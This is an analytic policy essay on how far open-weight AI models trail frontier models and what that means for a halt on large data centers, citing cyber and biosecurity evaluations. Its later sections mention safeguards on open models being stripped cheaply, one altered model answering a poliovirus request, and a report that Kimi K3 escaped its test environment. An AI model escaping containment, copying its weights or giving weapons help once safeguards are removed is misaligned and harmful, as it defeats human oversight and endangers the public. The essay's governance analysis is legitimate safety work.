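Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model won at least 5 percent of these comparisons. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher.

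The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a gap of 7 points and a lag of three months, so the lag had grown slightly. Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

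*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), gives the newest estimate, based on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. The lag always grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate made on a release date will look shorter than an average over time. Earlier lags at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

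Forecasts that the lag will vanish have a poor record so far. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis' main index in June and found that it reached zero on December 3, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't trust the line himself, and when he repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout.

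In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, see a faster trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests. In the second, which began with OpenAI's o1, an open-weight model matched o1's first version after 8.5 months. In the third, the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

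Three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model counts as the start of each. The result also doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding, because the time needed to match the first model of an era can shrink while the leaders move further ahead. Cloutier and his coauthors caution that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their tests. They also point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so the gap between laboratories can be much longer than the gap between their products.

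The lag also varies with the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months in computer security, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February on 70 fairly narrow tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched one from November 2025. The Institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios and the model may have failed at long-term planning rather than at hacking.

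CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reached similar results for the same model, placing it about four months behind in computer security and six overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the model's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a security index from Epoch AI. Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months. The lower estimates tend to come from short tasks and public tests, so the upper half of the range is probably the better guide for long, difficult work.

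### How far models for one gaming card trail

If a halt left only home computers running, the relevant lag would be how far models that fit on a single graphics card trail the best models of any size. Epoch AI estimated this lag at 6 to 12 months in 2025, using four measures. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model from July 2025, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

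Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 145 in February 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size has 17.5 gigabytes of weights, which fit on an RTX 5090. The best hosted models passed 145 between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142, and April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147. That makes the lag 10 to 12 months, or somewhat longer after allowing for the accuracy lost to quantization. One model is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the lag for small models has shrunk since 2025.

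Small models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in actual use. Epoch AI warns that their developers are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks. In its data, Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with about 15 billion parameters from December 2024, scored higher on the science test than the best Claude model of six months earlier, which put it less than six months behind the leading models. But it ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, which put it more than eighteen months behind.

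Votes are also an imperfect measure, because people may reward a pleasant style, and later small models did far better with voters. Still, anyone planning a halt should probably assume a lag of 6 to 12 months on test scores and a longer one on work that needs broad knowledge or many steps.

### How long until a smaller machine is enough

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less hardware. They improve the design of the model, choose better training text, or train it on the answers of a stronger model, a method called distillation. Suppose that a capability needs *k* times what a given machine offers, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years the requirement is *k* ÷ *a*^*t* times the machine, and the machine is just sufficient when:

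*t = ln(k) ÷ ln(a)*

Barnett cites estimates of *a* between 3 and 60 for the computing needed to train a model. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The low figure covers only the main stage of training, in models up to 2023. The highest come from tracking how the least computing any developer needed to reach a given score changed in later years, so they include later stages of training and the benefit of learning from existing models. They also rely on rough guesses of how much computing each developer used.

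The table applies the formula to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimate for Grok 4. It allows each machine a year to finish the job, uses the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, and counts a high-end gaming card as a third of an H100.

| Machine | *k* | Wait if *a* = 3 | If *a* = 10 | If *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 40 | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 H100s | 2,500 | 7.1 years | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
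| One gaming card | 120,000 | 10.6 years | 5.1 years | 2.9 years |

For any machine, the wait at the lowest rate is 3.7 times as long as at the highest. If machines also improve by a factor of *h* a year, *a* × *h* replaces *a* in the formula. With an illustrative *h* of 1.3, the longest wait in the table would fall from 10.6 years to 8.6.

The short waits are somewhat doubtful. A 60-fold yearly improvement would have to continue for almost three years, for a total of 120,000-fold, before one gaming card was enough. Even then, the card might not have enough memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-gigabyte card can train a model of only about 2 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether a model that small could ever match Grok 4. Memory limits affect the waits for 16 or 1,000 H100s less, and those waits matter more for a government that plans to leave small clusters unmonitored.

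None of these rates applies to running a model. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which raises the cost of training but reduces the memory needed to run the model. Another developer can spend less on training and let the model think longer about each answer, which makes it more expensive to use. Because the two costs can move in opposite directions, a 60-fold fall in the cost of training is weak evidence of how the cost of running a model has changed.

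The main requirement for running a model is usually memory. For a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits and a card with 32 gigabytes, *k* is about 16. The value of *a* for memory does not seem to be well established, but comparing two models gives a rough indication. Qwen3-235B scored 146 in July 2025, and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 145 seven months later with about a seventh of the memory. If the memory needed for a fixed capability fell sevenfold a year, a single card could run a model as capable as today's trillion-parameter models in 1.4 years. If it fell only threefold a year, this would take 2.5 years.

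These waits apply to new models. The memory needed by a model already on someone's disk doesn't change unless the model is quantized. Capability spreads to weaker machines when somebody trains and publishes a smaller replacement, so a halt to all new training would also stop that spread.

### What could lengthen the lag

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months because companies choose to give expensive work away, and some have become less willing to do so. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarizes a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Meta, which had published its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot tightened its license terms between Kimi K2 and K3. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model under a permissive license, but the license for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial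 use. RedMonk also found that developers were taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model.

If a developer doesn't publish a model, people have no copy to keep running after a halt, whereas a stricter license would not stop copies from running. According to the head of Amazon Web Services, few open-weight developers have found a clear way to recover their costs. More of them may therefore stop publishing, but several have other reasons to continue. Nvidia's free models help it sell chips, Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers, and the Chinese government supports open-weight developers as part of its industrial policy. Amazon itself published Ergo in December.

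The growing size of the best open-weight models could also widen the gap between what servers and home computers can run. At 4 bits per parameter, Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model would take up 1,200 gigabytes, almost all the memory of two servers with eight H100s each.

Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, face two further obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that tighter American rules have made it harder for them to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies have also improved their defenses against distillation, which several Chinese laboratories deny relying on. Tom's Hardware expects the lag, currently three to six months, to grow to as much as nine.

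It gives no calculation for the nine months, and Raschka's figures do not yet show such a lag for the best Chinese model. But models released in late 2026 may have finished much of their training before the new rules took effect, so it is too early to dismiss the prediction. Kimi K3.1 Pro already compares less favorably on a different index, the latest version of Artificial Analysis' main index, where it scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Some of that difference comes from new tests, including one that measures how often a model invents facts.

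A shortage of memory chips would slow both groups of users. It would limit Huawei's output of AI chips and leave Chinese developers with less computing power for training. Makers of gaming cards, laptops and phones compete with data centers for memory, and if prices rose enough, they might put less of it in their products. Models that run on home computers could then fall further behind the best models, even while small models kept improving.

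The greatest uncertainty may be how much computing the best models will use for each answer. So far this has had little effect on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing per question than the ordinary GPT-5.5, scored only about one point higher, well within the margin of error. But the index relies largely on questions that a model can answer fairly quickly. If a hard problem takes a million tokens, an RTX 5090 running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model needs at least two hours. If it takes 100 million, the same card needs nearly nine days. People with only home hardware would then fall behind on the hardest work even if they had equally good weights.

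### Progress after a halt

Halting the large data centers would slow the improvement of open-weight models but not end it. Anyone with suitable hardware could continue training existing models for particular tasks, and groups could pool scattered machines for larger runs. Both would start from weights that had already cost millions of dollars to produce.

People could also improve the software that gives a model instructions, tools, memory and ways to check its work, often with little computing. Cloutier and his coauthors found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, but people got better results from Opus because Anthropic had put more effort into this software. The UK AI Security Institute did not tune its software for the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks its results may slightly underestimate their best performance. After a halt, thousands of programmers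 would have a strong reason to look for such gains.

Research into more efficient training could continue too, and AI models would do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of programming.

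If open-weight models trailed OpenAI's agents by six months at this work, those available in October would have completed perhaps a quarter of the shorter tasks. That is a guess, since OpenAI measured its own agents in its own workplace. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day on the agents in October, at list prices. Few people could afford that once a halt had made chips scarce.

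Epoch AI's index allows a rough estimate of how quickly open-weight models might catch up with hosted models that a halt had switched off. The leading open-weight models gained about 14 points a year from Llama 2 70B to Kimi K2.6. If a halt froze the best hosted models 8 points ahead, open-weight developers would match them in about seven months at that rate, 14 months at half that rate, and a little over two years at a quarter of it.

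Open-weight models would improve more slowly during any serious halt than they have in the past, because their developers would lose much of their hardware and could no longer learn from better hosted models. The models might also reach a level that more training on small clusters could not improve. But a country that kept its data centers open could progress much faster.

For these reasons, Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research if they wanted a halt to last more than a few months. He suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which may be possible because fairly few people can currently advance the best models. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might keep inspectors out of secret research programs, just as they might keep them out of military data centers. Interviews would also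 become much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett uses these trends to argue that governments may one day conclude that AI development is too dangerous to continue, but may by then be unable to restrain it. His plan to prevent this would limit training and keep all but the smallest groups of chips in monitored data centers. The plan works only while dangerous models need large clusters to train and governments know where those clusters are.

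He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose control, and judges how easily they could reverse each one:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new methods and longer computation per answer; the creation of dangerous models; their release; the release of models that can survive on their own |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training on scattered machines; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
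| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These developments reinforce each other. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller cluster can produce a dangerous model, so authorities have to monitor smaller clusters. If smugglers have scattered many chips, those clusters are harder to find. Barnett thinks that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, governing AI by controlling computing power would probably be infeasible.

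There would be no clear signal when restraint became impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Researchers also lack a reliable test of whether a system could drive the development of dangerous successors by itself. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by finding existing chips, building location tracking into new ones, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, requiring developers to report capabilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China.

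The argument depends heavily on Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model. The definition covers models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. This breadth makes sense for prevention, since people can modify a published model however they like, but it also means they could disagree about whether developers have already released a model that qualifies. Barnett assumes that they have not. If he is wrong, part of the window has already closed, and a limit on training alone would come too late.

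The lack of a visible threshold is not a strong reason for haste, because the last chance to act could be near, decades away or already past. The same argument would have supported early action in 2020 and will support it in 2035. To decide how much to spend on precautions, a government also needs to estimate how fast its options are disappearing, and the published rates for training efficiency alone imply waits that differ almost fourfold. Barnett's best answer is that his first measures, searching for smuggled chips and requiring reports from a few large companies, are cheap. They would probably be worthwhile even if the danger were distant.

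Critics can also object that Barnett treats restraint too much as all or nothing. A halt that left thousands of small clusters running could still delay the next generation of models by years. Barnett partly accepts this point, writing that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. He wants high assurance because a single dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

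Barnett's claim that the window is closing seems compatible with the growing share of chips in the hands of a few companies. He agrees that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and that this makes tracking easier. But he worries about the absolute number of chips elsewhere, because a fixed number of untracked chips becomes more useful every year as training gets more efficient. He seems to be right about this, since a government could track a larger percentage of the world's chips than before and still miss enough for a dangerous training run.

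One of his proposals would deliberately increase the concentration. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud providers instead. That would make a later halt easier, but universities and small companies would depend more on those providers, and people who wanted to keep their data private would have fewer ways to run a model themselves.

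## Whether the remaining models matter if they trail the best ones

If a halt stopped every hosted model, the best model still running would probably be an open-weight one, a few months behind the best hosted models. Whether it would still be worth worrying about depends on the danger. A trader who uses AI to outguess other traders gains little from a model that is worse than theirs. But someone who wants help making a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not a better one exists.

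### How a lag could protect people

The case for worrying less starts with who reaches a dangerous ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions. Chips turn the developer's spending *i* into a number of operations, and training methods turn the operations into performance:

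*p = methods(chips(i))*

Both conversions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect) and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

An ability can spread to smaller companies while the leader stays ahead. If an ability costs $900 million to develop today and the cost falls threefold each year, a much smaller company could reproduce it for $11 million after four years. But a leader still spending $900 million would by then have a model that would cost $73 billion to train with today's chips and methods.

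The biggest spenders will therefore usually encounter dangerous abilities first and have some time to act before others catch up. They could use their models to find software flaws and get them fixed before weaker models can exploit them. They can also run many more copies of their models than an attacker can.

Pilz and colleagues point out several limits to this protection. Some fields favor attack so strongly that a better model may not help. For example, even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model. The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. In their basic analysis, they assume that everyone trains their own AI, but a developer that publishes its weights immediately gives others the benefit of its spending.

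In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the lag between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes controlling the most advanced models from controlling a fixed level of ability. Governments can track the most advanced models by watching the largest computing clusters. But models that can help a novice attack a power grid keep getting cheaper to build, so a government that wanted to restrict that ability forever would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough soil came under suspicion.

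Toner would use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, building defensive software with the best models, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She also supports delaying the release of new abilities to lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has already spread to a given extent.

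The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly conclude in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting access can gain only a few months, and that a single advance in training could undo it. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is software that automatically finds security flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

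This precedent is encouraging, although Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a period when teenagers could take down major websites. They also expect danger to schools, hospitals and power grids that lack good defenses now. In their account, the US government has done little about resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can restrict a few companies acting alone. Trailing models will therefore be less dangerous in the way these arguments suggest only if people strengthen defenses soon enough.

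### A twelve-month measure and a four-month lag

Suppose that a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in month 0 and an open-weight model matches it *L* months later. A protective measure takes *T* months to deploy, and work on it begins in month *s*. If the measure isn't ready when the open-weight model arrives, people remain exposed for:

*s + T − L months*

If open-weight models lag by four months and a measure takes twelve months to complete, people who start work on it in month 0 are exposed for eight months. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions. In the last two rows, a halt in month 2 slows open-weight development to a quarter of its usual speed, so the remaining two months of progress take eight months.

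| Assumption | Open-weight model has the ability | Protection is complete | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts at once | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| The lag is seven months | Month 7 | Month 12 | 5 months |
| Officials need three months to decide | Month 4 | Month 15 | 11 months |
| A forecast lets work start eight months early | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| A halt slows open-weight progress | Month 10 | Month 12 | 2 months |
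| The halt also delays protection by six months | Month 10 | Month 18 | 8 months |

A halt can therefore make a lag that was too short almost long enough, but it has no benefit if it delays the defensive work as much as it delays the open-weight model. This could happen if the defenders relied on hosted models to write and test their fixes.

Protection also tends to arrive gradually. If a twelfth of hospitals became safe each month, a third would be safe by month 4, and an average of one third would be unprotected over the following eight months. This partial protection helps against an attacker who picks targets at random, but much less against one who looks for hospitals that are still vulnerable. If new dangerous abilities appeared every four months, governments would have to run three of these twelve-month programs at once.

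Forecasts look like the easiest way to gain time, but they only help if someone acts on them. Toner cites OpenAI's assessment of its early 2025 system Deep Research, which found that the company's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. More than a year later, governments were still putting basic measures in place. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in the autumn of 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States also issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

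### What open-weight models can do in computer security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Its July 2026 study of computer security found a lag of four to seven months, and also shows what trailing models can do in absolute terms. The 70 short tasks span four levels of difficulty, from 18 that suit a technical person with little security experience to 8 that normally require an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months at every level.

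In the simulated attack on a company network, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 progressed about as efficiently as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best at hacking. But a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the Claude Opus models. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who tried again a few times when DeepSeek's model refused a task.

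The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A later test suggests they had not done so by July. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before the company published its weights. One part of the test measured how far a model could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running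 code of their choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, though it looks weak compared with the best models. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. At a success rate of 10 percent, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65 percent chance of breaking into at least one. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, and the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. Still, the existence of better models does not make K3 less dangerous to a small company with bad security.

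Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern. On a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved none, K3 stayed on course through long attacks and recovered from failed approaches, but it had no confirmed success on a harder set. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro, so a halt in December 2026 would probably leave a model somewhat better at hacking than the one tested.

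The Decoder suggests a reason K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general tasks. US officials accuse Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's models, whose filters block requests about advanced hacking. If the accusation is true, K3 would have learned programming from those answers but not much about attacks. This explanation is speculative, but it would mean that filters on a hosted model can also slow the spread of an ability to open-weight models.

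### The evidence on biological weapons

Biological risk is harder to test because nobody can safely run an experiment from the first question to the finished weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found the abilities of several open-weight models "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. In a cruder example from MacCarthy, a researcher told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

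Information is only an early step, however. Guerra points out that an attacker would still have to get the materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarizes an analysis of a 2025 trial in which novices did laboratory work with AI help. The models did not make the novices more successful, and SecureBio and RAND found that the models often gave wrong advice. The trial is some of the most direct evidence available, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

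AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched its experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024, and later exceeded them by up to 60 percent. It also finds that models now do better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. The best open-weight models trail by less than a year, so they have probably matched the experts on the chemistry and biology questions too.

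The newest hosted models may not be pulling further ahead in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability in OpenAI's November flagship. If progress on these tests is slowing, open-weight models could catch up, as Pilz and colleagues expect to happen near a performance ceiling. The testers also found that an early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The developer of an open-weight model would have to make a correction like this before release.

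This evidence doesn't show that an open-weight model would let a novice build a biological weapon. But the few months by which open models trail the best ones are a poor reason for confidence, because the remaining obstacles seem to be access to laboratories and materials more than that lag. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) also discusses AI that designs viruses, though so far these infect bacteria, not people. Specialized biological models can need far less computing power than a chatbot, so a halt on the largest data centers might not affect them at all.

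### How a released model can improve

People can also make a model more capable after its release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried this before publishing gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking exercises, and gave it a web browser for the biological work. It still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

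That result is reassuring about gpt-oss in August 2025 but much less so about later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5, released the same month, as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution. Eight months later, Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, though the index doesn't measure biological knowledge specifically.

A new training method can improve a model more than extra training with an old method. In early 2025 researchers made s1, a research model, by training an open-weight Qwen model from the previous September on 1,000 worked solutions that showed the reasoning step by step. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 27 to 57 percent. Tests at release therefore give only a minimum for what a model may eventually do. Toner counts a similar sudden improvement in hacking among the ways her strategy could fail. The solutions used to train s1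 came from one of Google's hosted models, so a halt would cut off new ones, but anyone could still use collections already downloaded.

### Who would have the best model after a halt

Defenders can use the lag only if they have better models than attackers. Halting hosted models would remove that advantage and leave the two sides roughly level. If the halt also banned running open-weight models, defenders could fall behind, because a hospital would obey the ban and a criminal gang might not.

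An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a partial test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyze the attack with hosted models. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving its systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that the company didn't name the hosted models, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies Claude Opus and Fable among them.

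So these defenders worked without hosted models even though no halt was in force, and they were up against agents from OpenAI, one of the leading developers. GLM-5.2 fits on a single server with eight H100s, which many companies could own or rent. In a July letter against prohibiting open weights, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Several signatories sell chips or computing power to users of open-weight models, but the Hugging Face case supports this argument.

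It is only one case, though, and an unusually favorable one. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, and its staff used the model to study an intrusion they had already detected. Defenders would lose more in the search for unknown flaws, where the hosted models did far better than K3. Even there, the loss would come gradually, because on the first day of a halt an attacker with K3 couldn't exploit the hardest flaws either. As open-weight models improved, they would begin to find flaws that hosted models would otherwise have helped to fix months earlier. Repairs finished before the halt would keep working, as would fuzzers, backups and DNA screening.

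The claim that a halt disables defenders is therefore too strong if the halt covers only hosted models, but quite persuasive if it forbids all AI.

### Exempting defensive work

A halt could let a few monitored data centers keep running hosted models for defense. This would take very little computing power. If each copy of a model needed eight H100s, a thousand copies would need 8,000, or about 0.02 percent of the world's estimated stock in November 2026.

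Deciding what counts as defense would be much harder. Someone who wants to fix a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it can make the same request, as Hugging Face's staff discovered. An exemption would probably have to apply to approved people and organizations rather than to particular requests. It wouldn't need to include every school and hospital that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, because a small approved team could search widely used software for flaws and send the repairs to the software's makers, who would distribute them as ordinary updates.

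Other governments would also have to believe that the exempt machines were doing only this, but a state could develop cyberweapons and call it defensive research. The exempt weights would remain a target for thieves.

An exemption makes least sense if governments ordered the halt because they no longer trusted the hosted model. As Pilz and colleagues note, an AI that people struggle to control is hard to use for defense. Governments could instead exempt only older hosted models with a good record. But if open-weight models trail by four to seven months, a hosted model more than about seven months old would usually be no better than one anybody could download. It might still be stronger in some areas, such as difficult exploits, so the exemption would have some value, but less than it first appears.

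### Misaligned systems and human misuse

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. If it is a hosted model whose weights have not left the developer's servers, even a partial halt can deal with it, because the authorities need to reach only one company and its cloud partners. Thousands of people might still be running open-weight models, but those would be weaker and would not pose the same danger unless they shared the fault. Being able to stop hosted models is therefore useful in such cases.

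The halt has to work quickly, because a system that copied its weights elsewhere would become much like a released model. Governments would also want to keep the halt in force until they understood the fault, and the longer that took, the more the defensive losses described above would matter.

A misaligned model that is already public is a harder problem. MacCarthy cites security researchers who say that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's site. Closing large data centers would help if such a model could do serious damage only with many copies working together. But if one copy could do the damage alone, a few copies left running elsewhere could be enough, since all copies have the same weights and may share the same fault.

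Stopping every hosted model could make this second problem worse if those models were trustworthy and could help find and contain the released one. It would be better to stop only the clouds that offer the misaligned model. Toner says her case for adaptation doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The lag is less reassuring here than it is against human misuse.

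People who deliberately misuse AI can choose between hosted and open-weight models. Hosted models are better for the authorities because the companies running them can monitor their use. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned their accounts and reported them. If a halt closed Claude, such people might move to an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company would notice. For abilities that open-weight models already have, closing individual accounts therefore seems better than a general halt, except perhaps against fraud and other harms that depend on large volumes of computing.

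A halt does more to reduce misuse when a hosted model gains a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has yet. Stopping that model, and any training that would reproduce the ability, gives people time to prepare even though millions of older copies remain in use. In the earlier timeline, such a halt reduced the period of exposure from eight months to two. An incomplete halt can therefore still help a lot, provided that the people working on the protection can continue their work.
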